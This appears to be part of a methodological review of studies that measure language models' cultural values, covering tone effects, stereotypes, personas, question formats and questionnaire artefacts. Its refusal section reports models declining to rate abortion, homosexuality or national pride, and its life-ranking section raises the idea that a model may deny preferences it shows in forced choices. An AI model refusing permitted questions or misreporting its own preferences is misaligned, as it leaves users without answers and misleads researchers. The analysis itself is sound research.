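Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. The larger shift is about as large as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the study by Tao and colleagues, so tone can matter as much as the difference a researcher hopes to measure. Averaging over ten personas doesn't remove the effect of tone if all ten prompts are neutral, because any effect the neutral tone has on all of them remains in the average.

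The two most consistent models, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-4o-mini, are among the furthest from any country. Along with Qwen2.5-1.5B, they lie outside the range of the 88 countries on the map. This is less surprising given that the map shows countries' averages. GPT-4o-mini gave homosexuality a 10 every time, whereas a country can average 10 only if everyone in it says 10. Many individual Danes would also fall outside the range of countries if they were placed on the map. In this respect, a model is more like a single respondent than a country. Consistent answers do not change that, and Nguyen and Ahmad describe their ratio as a test of reliability, not validity.

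### What the ratio gets wrong

The ratio is a poor test of whether a model resembles a country, because its "signal" is the spread between models. Suppose twelve models all rate the justifiability of divorce close to 8, with a spread of 0.1 between them, while each model's answers vary by 0.3 with chance and wording. The ratio is 3, so every model fails. But if countries' averages range from 2 to 9, all twelve models are clearly at the permissive end, and they fail only because their ratings are so similar. Adding a thirteenth model that answered 1 would increase the spread and lower every model's ratio, even though the original twelve would answer no more consistently than before.

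A high ratio therefore means that a question does not distinguish one model from another. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is nearer to Denmark than to Jordan should compare the noise with the differences between countries. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 before attributing a culture to a model. Their rule could remove the questions on which models agree most, and those questions may be the best evidence that the models share a cultural lean.

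They also add the two kinds of noise together, which they acknowledge is a cautious choice. If chance and wording act independently, the usual way to combine their spreads is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. By that method, about 37 of the 117 published ratios would still be above 1, instead of 49. That is a substantial share, and the shifts caused by tone do not depend on the ratio. The results therefore cast doubt on precise positions more than on the general finding that models lean towards self-expression. All ten models with a position were on that side of the map when the prompt was neutral.

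### When a model refuses

Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B have no position because neither answered all ten questions. Llama refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in response to any of the 30 prompts. AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, always refused to answer the question about national pride and often refused others. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute such refusals to safety training, which makes models less likely to give opinions on sensitive subjects.

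Survey researchers have a similar problem with people who decline to answer, since these people may differ from those who answer. Leaving out both models limits the map to models that answer questions about abortion and national pride. Filling in the missing answers is no better. When Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT the middle answer on national pride as a test, it landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They did not endorse this placement, because a refusal does not indicate a moderate opinion.

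Refusals can also distort the remaining results. The highest ratio in the study, 5.56, was for AceGPT on abortion, but the model had answered only 5 of 10 repeated runs and 9 of 30 prompts. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can create other problems. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the survey's own wording, but the reworded question was the least reliable of the ten. When they restored the original wording, the question's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

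Even a refusal can depend on the model's settings. Llama never rated homosexuality at temperature 0, but it did in three of ten runs at temperature 1. Reporting how often a model refuses, and under what conditions, makes more sense than treating refusals as missing data to fill in. For someone who wants to discuss abortion with a chatbot, a refusal may matter more than the model's position on a cultural map.

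### Sampling the uses of one model

Defenders of these studies could reply that a claim about one model does not require a sample of respondents. If the claim is that GPT-4o rates abortion as more justifiable than Danes do, researchers need to study only GPT-4o, just as a biographer of one Dane does not have to interview the others. This is a good answer to the complaint that one model is too small a sample. It also means that researchers need not call repeated runs a population.

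A claim about how a model answers in general requires a sample of the prompts, languages and settings in which people use it. Nguyen and Ahmad's 30 prompts were a better sample than one prompt, but they were all in English and all told the model that it was a person, which few users do. Nguyen and Ahmad also kept the question format the same, though Khan and colleagues found that changing the format can change the answers.

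A researcher could list the relevant languages, tones and formats, draw combinations at random, and run the model at the temperature its users get. To compare two models, she should give both the same prompts, just as Hofstede compared people in the same occupations. The company that runs the model has the best records of how common each kind of use is. She may not know this, so she can report the results for each language separately.

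Separate results would be useful even if she knew the proportions. Wallace warned that averaging the personalities of a king and his commoners would produce a hybrid that represented neither. If a model gives very different answers in Arabic and in English, the average likewise represents neither set of answers, and might place the model near a country that it does not resemble in either language.

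## Stereotyping: treating a nation as one typical person

A researcher could ask a Dane how important religion is in her own life, how important she thinks it is to the typical Dane, or how important she thinks it is to the typical Egyptian. Values surveys use the first kind of question. The other two are about her beliefs about other people, and such a belief is a national stereotype when many people share it.

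Stereotypes can be accurate. Someone who has lived in Denmark for sixty years has met thousands of Danes and might know quite well what they are like. Gorer relied partly on this kind of knowledge when he drew on interviews with Russians and others who knew Russian life. Psychologists have since tested how accurate such knowledge is.

### Do people know what their compatriots are like?

Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as one from anxious to calm (*National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, 2005). They compared the answers with measurements of real people's personalities. For 30 of the cultures they had self-descriptions from 25,732 people, and for 47 they had 11,479 ratings of individuals by someone who knew them.

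Two raters from the same culture agreed only modestly on the stereotype, but averages over about 81 raters per culture were very consistent, with a typical reliability of 0.94. Yet these averages were almost unrelated to measured traits. Terracciano and colleagues calculated 70 correlations between the two, and the median was 0.04.

Canada and the United States are the clearest example. Canadians and Americans had similar measured personality profiles (a correlation of 0.66), but Canadians' descriptions of the typical Canadian correlated negatively with Americans' descriptions of the typical American (−0.53). Canadians' ratings of their own national character were among the highest in the study for agreeableness, and Americans' were among the lowest. Their measured agreeableness was nearly the same, at 49.9 for Canadians and 49.1 for Americans, on a scale where the standard deviation among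 individuals is 10.

Stereotypes also seemed to exaggerate differences between cultures. When people rated the typical member of their own culture, German-speaking Swiss gave a conscientiousness rating 28 points higher than Indonesians did. The largest measured difference between any two cultures was 8 points. The researchers standardised the stereotype and personality scales separately, so a point is not quite equivalent on both, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

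Terracciano and colleagues considered that students in some countries may judge everybody more harshly. They subtracted each student's rating of the typical American from the rating of the typical compatriot, and got essentially the same results. They also considered the reference-group effect, which could make every nation's measured average look alike. They replied that the averages did vary, and that self-descriptions and ratings by others largely agreed on how they varied. So the effect did not erase the differences, although it may have distorted some countries' scores more than others'.

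Unreliable measurement of the national averages may have hidden a weak relationship with the stereotypes, but it can hardly have reduced a strong one to a correlation of 0.04. *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017) compared its own national averages with the earlier ratings by acquaintances. Across 16 countries, the correlations for five broad traits ranged from 0.32 to 0.54 and averaged 0.39. If both sets of averages are equally accurate, each should correlate with the true averages at about √0.39, or 0.62. Perfectly accurate stereotypes should then have correlated with the measured averages at about 0.6.

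Later evidence supports the stereotypes slightly more. A replication in 26 cultures by Robert McCrae and others found "only weak traces of accuracy", according to *National character stereotypes mirror language use* (Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman, 2018), which adds that the wider debate about the accuracy of stereotypes continues. The psychologist Lee Jussim and his colleagues, who think that many stereotypes are fairly accurate, counted how often national stereotypes correlated with measured personality above 0.30. This happened for 17 per cent of 141 correlations from convenience samples and for three of the only seven (43 per cent) from representative samples. Even Jussim and his colleagues found national stereotypes to be the least accurate kind. Stereotypes about the sexes are more accurate, since women do score higher on average on warmth and men on assertiveness.

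All these studies measured personality. People might know more about their compatriots' values than about their personalities, because it is easier to see whether churches are full than whether the average neighbour is anxious.

### "You are an average human being"

Many prompts in studies of language models are about other people, such as Tao and colleagues' "average human being" and Luther and Brown's "average person". Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the instruction "Your role is an average person from {country}" in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. A human respondent who followed any of these instructions would be giving her opinion of other people. The researchers compared the models' answers with surveys in which people described themselves, so they were in effect comparing a stereotype with a self-report.

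If a claim is about imitation, asking a model about the average Egyptian is a reasonable way to test whether it can predict Egyptians' average answer. The same question is a much worse way to find out what the model's own values are, if it has any.

Suppose a woman is asked what the average human being thinks about God and abortion, and she gives the answers of a typical Finn. She is wrong about humanity, most of which is more religious than Finland, but she might be a devout Catholic herself. The finding that GPT-4o's "average human being" is close to Finns could likewise mean that the model has learned a mistaken picture of humanity. That would be a real bias, and it could matter to an Egyptian user, but it is different from having Finnish values. Alternatively, the instruction may have little effect on the model's answers. Researchers could investigate this by also asking for the model's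 own opinion and comparing the two sets of answers, at least on the questions it does not refuse.

The word "typical" causes a further problem when people disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's people say religion is very important (1) and 40 per cent say it is not at all important (4). The country's average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. A model could encode these figures accurately and still answer 1 every time, because that is the most common view. Its average over a thousand runs would be 1, and the researcher would conclude that the model overestimated the country's piety. This is the old confusion between modal personality and the character of a whole nation, but here the wording of the prompt encourages it.

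Sukiennik and colleagues asked ten models, five American and five Chinese, to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as average people from 20 countries. Averaged over all the models, the countries' scores were very close together and near the middle of almost every dimension, whereas the published scores for people were much further apart. The constants in Hofstede's formulas partly explain why the scores were near the middle, but not why they were so close together. Human stereotypes seem to exaggerate the differences between nations, but the models' averaged scores understated them. Averaging may have hidden larger differences in some models, however, and models can exaggerate on particular questions. The model tested by Durmus and colleagues, for example, greatly overstated Russian disapproval of sex outside marriage.

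### What a model could learn about a nation from text

A language model can pick up a stereotype from text that states it. People write that Canadians are polite, and a model trained to predict text learns to write that too. But Snefjella and colleagues found that a stereotype can also be present in text that does not mention the nation's character.

Snefjella and colleagues collected about 40 million tweets sent from Canada and the United States and found the words and emojis that most distinguished the two countries' tweets. They then showed people the 120 most Canadian or the 120 most American items and asked what sort of person would write like that. The imagined writers closely resembled the stereotypical Canadian and the stereotypical American, although the measured personalities of the two nations hardly differ. One possible explanation is that groups use language partly to set themselves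 apart from their neighbours. The researchers do not claim that the difference in language causes the stereotype, because something else might cause both.

If this is right, a model could still infer the stereotype of the polite Canadian from how Canadians write, even if every sentence about polite Canadians were deleted from its training text. A person who moves to Toronto can correct such an impression by meeting people, but a model that learns only from text would just get more of the same evidence. However, the tweet study didn't test any models, and its method magnifies differences by focusing on the 120 most distinctive items, when nearly everything Canadians tweet is in words that Americans use just as often.

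Outsiders also write a great deal about other people's countries. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models describe a culture as its own members would. They used a survey that asked people in nine countries what was most important in their culture, and sorted the answers into 11 topics, such as cuisine, customs and religious rituals. They then had three models describe each country 425 times and counted how often the same topics came up. Descriptions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched residents' priorities less closely for countries culturally further from the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant trend.

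The three models' mistakes were almost identical, with correlations above 0.97. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues see this as a systematic error that the models share, but some of it may come from the length of the answers. One Italian named only cuisine, body language and education, whereas a long description of Italy is likely to touch on most of the 11 topics. Because the researchers recorded only whether each topic appeared, anyone who wrote at length would seem to consider cuisine and architecture about equally important.

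### A model plays Americans and Koreans

Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025) report the most encouraging result for imitation in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*. In August 2023 they told GPT-4 that it was playing an adult from the United States or South Korea and gave it a ten-item personality test in English or Korean, 1,000 times for each combination of role and language. Earlier studies had found that Koreans score lower than Americans on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. GPT-4 reproduced all five differences when it played Americans in English and Koreans in Korean.

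All the differences go in the same direction, so a model that simply gave Koreans lower marks on every trait would also get five out of five. The sizes of the differences matched less well. The largest human difference was in openness, while the model's largest was in conscientiousness.

Much of the difference in conscientiousness came from the language. On a scale from 2 to 14, GPT-4 scored 12.57 as an American in English, 12.43 as a Korean in English and 11.57 as a Korean in Korean. Changing the nationality therefore lowered the score by 0.14, and changing the language lowered it by another 0.86. Nationality had the larger effect on extraversion, where the Korean role lowered the score by more than a point in either language. The human figures don't separate the two effects, because the Americans took the test in English and the Koreans in Korean.

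Niszczota and colleagues thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be relying on stereotypes, because national stereotypes are usually wrong and so would not have helped it get the differences right. The argument is fair, but one pair of countries is not enough to support it, because a stereotype that is wrong about most nations may be right about two. They propose a better test, which is whether models are more accurate on subjects where people's stereotypes are more accurate, such as differences between the sexes. They also call their evidence preliminary and say that models should not replace human participants.

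The simulated people were also far too similar to one another. American respondents' conscientiousness scores had a standard deviation of 2.64, while those of GPT-4's simulated Americans had one of only 0.75, although the researchers had set the temperature to its maximum. This lack of variation makes the two nations look more distinct than they are, even though GPT-4 understated the gap between the American and Korean averages (1.00 points, compared with a real gap of 1.38). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen real American is more conscientious than a randomly chosen real Korean about 65 per cent of the time. For the simulated people, the figure is nearly 80 per cent.

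### How much people differ within a country

To judge whether a model makes people too much alike, we need to know how much they really differ. Kajonius and Mac Giolla analysed an online personality test taken in English by 130,602 people in 22 countries. On average, country accounted for 1.8 per cent of the variation in the 30 traits measured. Knowing a stranger's country would reduce your typical error in guessing her score on such a trait by less than 1 per cent.

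This figure is probably too low for the world as a whole. Almost 70 per cent of the respondents lived in Australia, Britain, Canada or the United States, which are fairly similar. People elsewhere who volunteer for a long test in English may also be unusually like people in those countries. Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023) report larger differences in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, using 76 samples from 62 countries, many of them tested in translation. The standard deviation was 3.46 between national averages and 10 between individuals. Country therefore accounts for about 3.46² ÷ (3.46² + 10²), or 11 per cent, of the variation, though some of this must come from translation and small samples. Even then, knowing the stranger's country would reduce the typical error by only 5 or 6 per cent.

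Countries may well differ more in values than in personality. Of the 30 traits in Kajonius and Mac Giolla's data, countries differed most in liberalism, which is also the trait closest to what values surveys measure. But country accounted for 5.3 per cent of the variation in liberalism, so nearly all the variation was still within countries.

Models that answer in a national role lose most of this variety. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) placed individual Swedes, Japanese, Moldovans and Ghanaians on the cultural map and found a wide spread within each country. When the researchers had a model simulate 2,000 people from each country, many of the simulated people's positions overlapped. The word "average" in the prompt can explain some of this, as it can for Luther and Brown's models. But Niszczota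 and colleagues asked only for "an adult from South Korea" and also got a narrow spread.

### Building a population out of individuals

Abels and colleagues propose simulating many individual Ghanaians instead of one typical Ghanaian. They start with real respondents to the World Values Survey and take each one's answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map. A language model turns each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and the ten sentences form a persona. The researchers then ask a model to answer other questions as that person, repeat this for many respondents, and average the results.

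Abels and colleagues worried that a sentence about opposing homosexuality, for example, might lead a model to infer other conservative opinions. Their predictions were more accurate when the sentences were worded to discourage such inferences, which suggests that models may stereotype individuals as well as nations.

The researchers tested twelve models on 35 more questions in ten countries. The table shows how far the predicted national averages were from the real ones, as a percentage of the length of the answer scale.

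| How the prompt described the respondent | United Kingdom | Iceland | Ghana | Jordan | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical human | 12.4 | 12.5 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 16.4 |
| A typical person from the country | 11.7 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| Details such as age and education | 10.0 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 13.8 |
| Values of real respondents | 8.6 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 10.8 |

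Naming the country helped little overall, and for Iceland it made the predictions worse. The value-based personas reduced the error by about a third compared with the "typical human", and by more for Ghana and Jordan. On a question with a ten-point scale, an error of 10.8 per cent is about one point.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because each value-based persona includes ten of a person's real survey answers and the other prompts include none. Some of the test questions were also close to the ones used to make the personas. Given that God is very important to someone, it is easy to predict that religion is too. The method therefore shows that models can extend existing survey findings about people, which could be useful. It is not evidence that the models already contained much information about Ghanaians, and it has no bearing on the models' own values.

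Even these personas' answers varied less than people's. Abels and colleagues corrected this with a formula that spreads out the answers without changing their average, and used human answers to other questions to set the amount of spread. The corrected answers vary much more like people's, but largely because the researchers added that variation. They warn against treating such answers as real people's beliefs or using them in place of public consultation.

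### Are countries the wrong unit?

AlKhamissi and colleagues would say the problem starts earlier, with the decision to treat a country as a culture. This is one of six faults they found in a hand-picked set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They say they examined 20 benchmarks, but the table where they mark the faults lists 21 benchmarks.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked |
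|---|---|
| Taking material from websites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
| Treating a few annotators (the people who label the data) as representatives of their culture | 16 |
| Reducing moral judgement to survey scales or yes-or-no answers | 7 |
| Treating countries as cultures | 6 |
| Assuming that members of a culture agree | 6 |
| Removing questions from their historical and social context | 4 |

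The counts are rough. For example, the text criticises a benchmark called BBQ for leaving out context, but the table does not list that fault for BBQ. Two of the faults, relying on a few informants and assuming that a culture's members agree, were also faults of national character studies.

Only six benchmarks treat countries as cultures, but many of the others test for prejudice about race or sex, which doesn't require comparing countries. Nearly all the studies that place models near a nation do treat countries as cultures. Some benchmarks use even larger units. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that one puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and that another treats the Arabic language as "Middle Eastern culture".

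The case for comparing values by country is mainly practical. Survey organisations sample people by country, so the human data are grouped that way. Companies also have to obey the laws of each country they operate in. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly accept this case, writing that the nation can remain useful as "one layer among many", including for regulation and for comparisons.

The strength of the defence depends on the question. A regulator checking whether a chatbot describes Jordan's divorce law correctly is right to treat Jordan as a unit, because the law is the same whatever individual Jordanians think of it. Researchers can also legitimately compare a model with the national average if they report how widely people vary around it. But a company that adjusts its chatbot to the average Jordanian would commit the ecological fallacy if it assumed that this average described an individual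 user. Abels and colleagues found that once a persona included a person's values, adding their nationality improved the predictions only modestly. A few of a Jordanian user's own remarks might therefore be a better guide to her views than her nationality.

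## Projection: when the investigator supplies the trait

Researchers assume that a country can be treated as a unit before they collect any answers, and they also make assumptions about which traits a respondent has. Projection here means the investigator's error of reading such assumptions into the subject. The word has a different meaning in "projective" tests, where the subject is the one expected to project. When Wallace showed inkblots to the Tuscarora, for example, he expected each person to read their own concerns into a meaningless shape.

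Researchers studied films and folk tales for what Brodersen calls their "projective meanings", but these works are ambiguous enough that an anthropologist can also find her own expectations in them.

### Gorer and English aggression

For *Exploring English Character* (1955), Gorer analysed 5,000 questionnaires from people across the country, so he was not relying on a handful of emigrants. The questionnaire covered family life, neighbours, adolescence, sex, marriage, raising children, law and order, and religion. But according to Brodersen, Gorer approached the answers assuming that aggression was "the central problem" in understanding the English. He thought they controlled it to a remarkable degree, and that this control needed explaining. He also assumed that they were shy and lonely, and suggested that the policeman served as the Englishman's superego, the psychoanalytic term for the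 part of the mind that enforces moral rules.

A reviewer in the *Economist* wrote that the study gave Gorer "few surprises". The police were even more popular and loneliness even more widespread than he had expected, and concern with aggression stood out above everything else.

Gorer's survey could have disproved some of these expectations, for example if most people had said they disliked the police. The assumption about aggression was much harder to disprove. If an Englishman often lost his temper, that would show aggression was a problem for him, and if he never did, that would show how hard he worked to control it. Since either answer would confirm the assumption, surveying more people would not test it any better.

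Researchers who give Hofstede's questionnaire to a language model likewise assume that the model has some degree of individualism. The formula turns the model's answers into a score whether or not the model has anything like the trait. One way to check is to change the form of the questions and see whether the score stays about the same.

### The same questions in another form

Khan and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 four-option questions from the collection Durmus and colleagues assembled, and ran each prompt three times at temperature zero.

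The researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 to measure the effect of reversing the options or asking for numbers instead of words. Differences between countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. One step on a four-option question is 0.33, so a model's average shift exceeds 0.114 if its answers move one step in the same direction on slightly more than a third of such questions. All five models' answers changed significantly, and the average shift was often larger than 0.114. A researcher who used only one layout could easily mistake its effect for a cultural difference.

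Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a more practical task. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. The researchers varied whether a model compared two letters or rated each separately, how many points the scale had, whether the model gave reasons, and whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

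Asking for reasons had an effect of 0.77 on ratings for long-term orientation and 0.49 for indulgence, but only 0.015 for power distance. Changing the role had a significant effect on three of the six dimensions. Khan and colleagues considered the roles equivalent for this purpose, which is debatable, since a career coach might reasonably look for different things in a letter than an employer. The test also contains a projection of its own, because the collectivist letters reflect GPT-4o's version of collectivism. Low ratings for those letters may be a response to that version or to GPT-4o's writing style.

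The researchers next tested whether a few of Hofstede's dimensions could predict the rest. They divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer his questionnaire as a typical person from each of its assigned countries. They then grouped the countries using all six scores, and again using fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the published scores for people, so the result is not specific to models. A finding about individualism is therefore a poor basis for calling a model "American" in general.

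Finally, Khan and colleagues tried to steer the models towards 15 countries. On average, the distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between the answers of people in different countries. A program that searched for better prompts, using some of the human answers as examples, reduced the ratio to 1.94. They conclude that people from other countries are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model steered towards that nation.

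These ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because the human data summarize whole populations, whereas a model gives one answer at a time. If individuals within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale and national averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, the typical distance between two national averages is √2 × 0.114 = 0.16, and between one person and another country's average it is √(0.3² + 2 × 0.114²) = 0.34. The ratio is about 2.1, so an ordinary person would do no better than the models did with the improved prompts. The ratio of 6.14 is harder to explain. Six times the typical distance between countries would be almost the whole length of the scale, which is worse than random answering, so I would not rely on it much.

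### Ranking human lives

The best-known dispute about question format is over whether models value some nationalities above others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly made models choose between two states of the world, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones.

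They obtained these rates by fitting a curve for each country, U = a × ln(N) + b, where U is how much the model values saving N lives in that country. Suppose a is 1 for two countries, and b is 2.3 lower for the first. The model then values saving one person from the second country as much as saving e^2.3, or about ten, from the first.

Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking arose because the model had no way to call two lives equal. For every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis, they asked GPT-4o whether it preferred to save a person from one country or a person from the other. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale.

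Mazeika and colleagues published first, but their paper contains material for a reply. They write that a model may deny having such preferences "if asked outright". On this view, a model that answers neutrally is like an employer who says he has no preference between men and women but hires a man whenever he has to choose. They also checked for indifference by presenting each pair in both orders. A model with no preference tends to pick "A" every time or "B" every time, whatever the letter stands for, so its answers average out to 50–50. A forced choice handled this way need not create a ranking where none exists. The outcome rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also stayed similar across seven languages and several wordings and labels.

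A consistent choice can reflect a very weak preference. Someone who always takes the blue toothbrush instead of the red one may not care much about the colour. Varying the number of lives helps show how strong a preference is, since a weak one should change when many more lives are on the other side. Khan and colleagues compared only one life with one life, so they did not test the tenfold rate.

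A better test would ask GPT-4o to choose between saving ten Americans, saving one Japanese person, and "No preference". Anyone who values all lives equally should save the ten. If GPT-4o still chose "No preference", that answer would look like a way of avoiding the subject. If it saved the one Japanese person, Mazeika and colleagues would have much stronger evidence that it values lives unequally. Until someone tries this, the two studies mainly show that it is too simple to say either that GPT-4o values lives equally or that it doesn't.

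### Ticked answers and free ones

People rarely ask a chatbot to pick a number from 1 to 5. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers with written ones. Five models answered Hofstede's 24 questions and the ten behind the cultural map as people from Germany, Bangladesh and the United States. In different versions of the test, they chose from the usual options, chose from the same options in reverse order, wrote an answer with the instruction to take a clear stance, or wrote an answer without restrictions. GPT-4o then matched the written answers to the survey's options. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these matches by hand and agreed with about 96 per cent.

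Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match a culture better when they can answer freely. Their results for Germany on the cultural map questions, with English prompts, are more mixed. The table gives their scores for similarity to the survey answers, out of a maximum of 100, with partial credit for near misses.

| Model | Usual options | Reversed options | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 75.2 | 68.0 |
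| GPT-4 | 68.9 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 57.2 | 64.4 | 75.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 55.6 | 65.6 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Free answers brought three of the models closer to Germans and moved two further away, including the one that had been closest. With ten questions, a single answer can change the score by up to ten points, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But a researcher who used only the usual options would have scored DeepSeek-R1 more than 30 points closer to Germans than Llama, although their free answers were equally close.

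The models also avoided some questions when they wrote their own answers, which they never did with fixed options. About 5 per cent of the free answers for Germany and 7 per cent of those for the United States fitted none of the survey's options. Most of these concerned God or abortion, and one model replied that a relationship with God is a private matter. Kabir and colleagues suggest that such replies accurately reflect the individualism of German and American society.

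This example shows how easily projection happens, even to critics of the usual surveys. A chatbot might call religion private because Germans do, or because its developers trained it to stay out of arguments about religion. The models didn't call religion private when they played Bangladeshis, which supports the cultural explanation. But a request to play a devout person may override the training, and only a comparison with the same model before post-training could separate the two explanations.

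### A respondent with no opinions

If a respondent ticks 3, the midpoint, for every question in Hofstede's questionnaire, every bracket in the formulas is 3 − 3 = 0. Each score then equals its constant, which the researcher chooses.

Suppose country A scores 40 for power distance and 75 for individualism, country B scores 55 and 50, and country C scores 70 and 20. The table shows how far the respondent is from each country.

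| Constants (power distance, individualism) | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Nearest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 85.0 | 74.3 | 72.8 | C |
| 50, 50 | 26.9 | 5.0 | 36.1 | B |
| 40, 70 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 58.3 | A |

The respondent seems to come from the most hierarchical and collectivist of the three countries when the constants are 0, as Khan and colleagues set them, and from the most individualist when they are 40 and 70. His answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the researcher's choice of constants.

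Real results can depend on the constants in a similar way. Kabir and colleagues knew the constants were not public and tried to avoid the problem by comparing ranks. This works for ranking several countries on one dimension, because the same constant is added to every country's score. But they also ranked a model's six scores against each other and compared the order with that of a country's six published scores. If a model scores 10 on individualism and 5 on power distance before the constants are added, the order reverses when the constant for power distance is 10 higher than the one for individualism. In any case, only three of their 60 correlations of this kind with English prompts were statistically significant, about as many as one would expect by chance.

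### Do models have the human dimensions?

Some real models are nearly as empty as this respondent. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire with 300 statements. Five answered every statement with the same number.

The researchers wanted to know whether differences between the other models reflected personality or only a habit of choosing high or low numbers. They could test this because the questionnaire contains opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first kind and disagree with the second, so across many people the average answers to the two kinds should be negatively correlated. A respondent who tends to choose high numbers will agree with both, which pushes the correlation upwards.

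The correlation for neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious or upset, was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models. Habit accounts for (1 + r) ÷ 2 of the differences between respondents that come from either habit or the trait, where r is the correlation. That is 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across all five personality traits, habit's share was 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models.

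Meyer and colleagues found that the models clustered near the midpoint of the scale. If developers had trained them all to be similarly calm and pleasant, they should have clustered at its calm end. The finding therefore counts against the objection that such training makes real personality vary little between models, so that habit would explain most of the remaining differences even if every model was reliably calm.

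The habit was weaker in the ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and it may be weaker still in newer ones. Meyer and colleagues also tested only personality and attitudes to risk. Hofstede's subtractions remove a uniform preference for high or low numbers, so the habit should distort his scores less. But even with the habit removed, the scores may not measure individualism.

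Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, including some about values, and found that a single component accounted for 47 per cent of the differences in the models' scores. The component partly reflected how socially desirable a model's answers were, and partly how readily it claimed to have feelings and bodily sensations. Models disagreed less about many such claims when told to answer as a typical human. Two models might therefore get different scores for empathy mainly because one is more willing to speak as if it had an inner life.

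Any name for a statistical component is an interpretation, and these researchers could have projected as easily as Gorer. Unlike him, they asked three people who did not know their hypothesis to rate what the statements were about. The ratings supported the interpretation, but explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how strongly the statements related to the component.

Other studies have tested whether models' answers group together as people's do, which is a basic part of measurement equivalence:

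- *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a test in which three models tended to agree with opposite statements, and their answers did not form the five groups found in people.
- *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that 37 models reproduced the human grouping of questions about work performance. On 17 questions about engagement with work, their similarity to people averaged 0.86 out of 1. That looks impressive until one learns that random arrangements averaged 0.76, and ten of the models did no better than chance.
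- *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that human groupings fit models' answers to personality questionnaires poorly. But when researchers inferred values from models' free writing, the results largely reproduced Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite.

Schwartz's values are the most promising case for the view that models have something like human values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) notes that a short version of his questionnaire is also more comparable across European countries than the World Values Survey's scales are across the world. Yet *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), which compared models with 53,472 people, found his circular arrangement of values in models' answers only with certain prompts, according to Didenko and colleagues. And a model trained on a great deal of text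 about people could reproduce how their values fit together without holding any of them.

### Results that survive many formats

Defenders of these tests reasonably reply that a result that holds across many formats can't be an artefact of any one of them. Didenko and colleagues' ranking of models, for example, held across seven topics and four roles. For the eleven models they also tested in Russian and at a second temperature, it held across those changes too.

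But a fault that all the formats share will also persist across them. Meyer and colleagues queried their models in ten different ways, and signs of habitual answering appeared in all ten. Didenko and colleagues always presented the two options of each scenario in the same order. They could automatically identify the option that raised a model's score in 141 items, and it came second in 129 of them. A model that habitually chose the second option would therefore score high on every topic and in both languages. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but no one can now tell from the records how large or sensitive the pilot was. The researchers plan to repeat the test with the options reversed.

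Comparing results across formats is a stronger check when the formats are likely to produce different errors. Didenko and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which models answered a values questionnaire and completed descriptions of situations in their own words. The median correlation between a model's two sets of results was 0.04.

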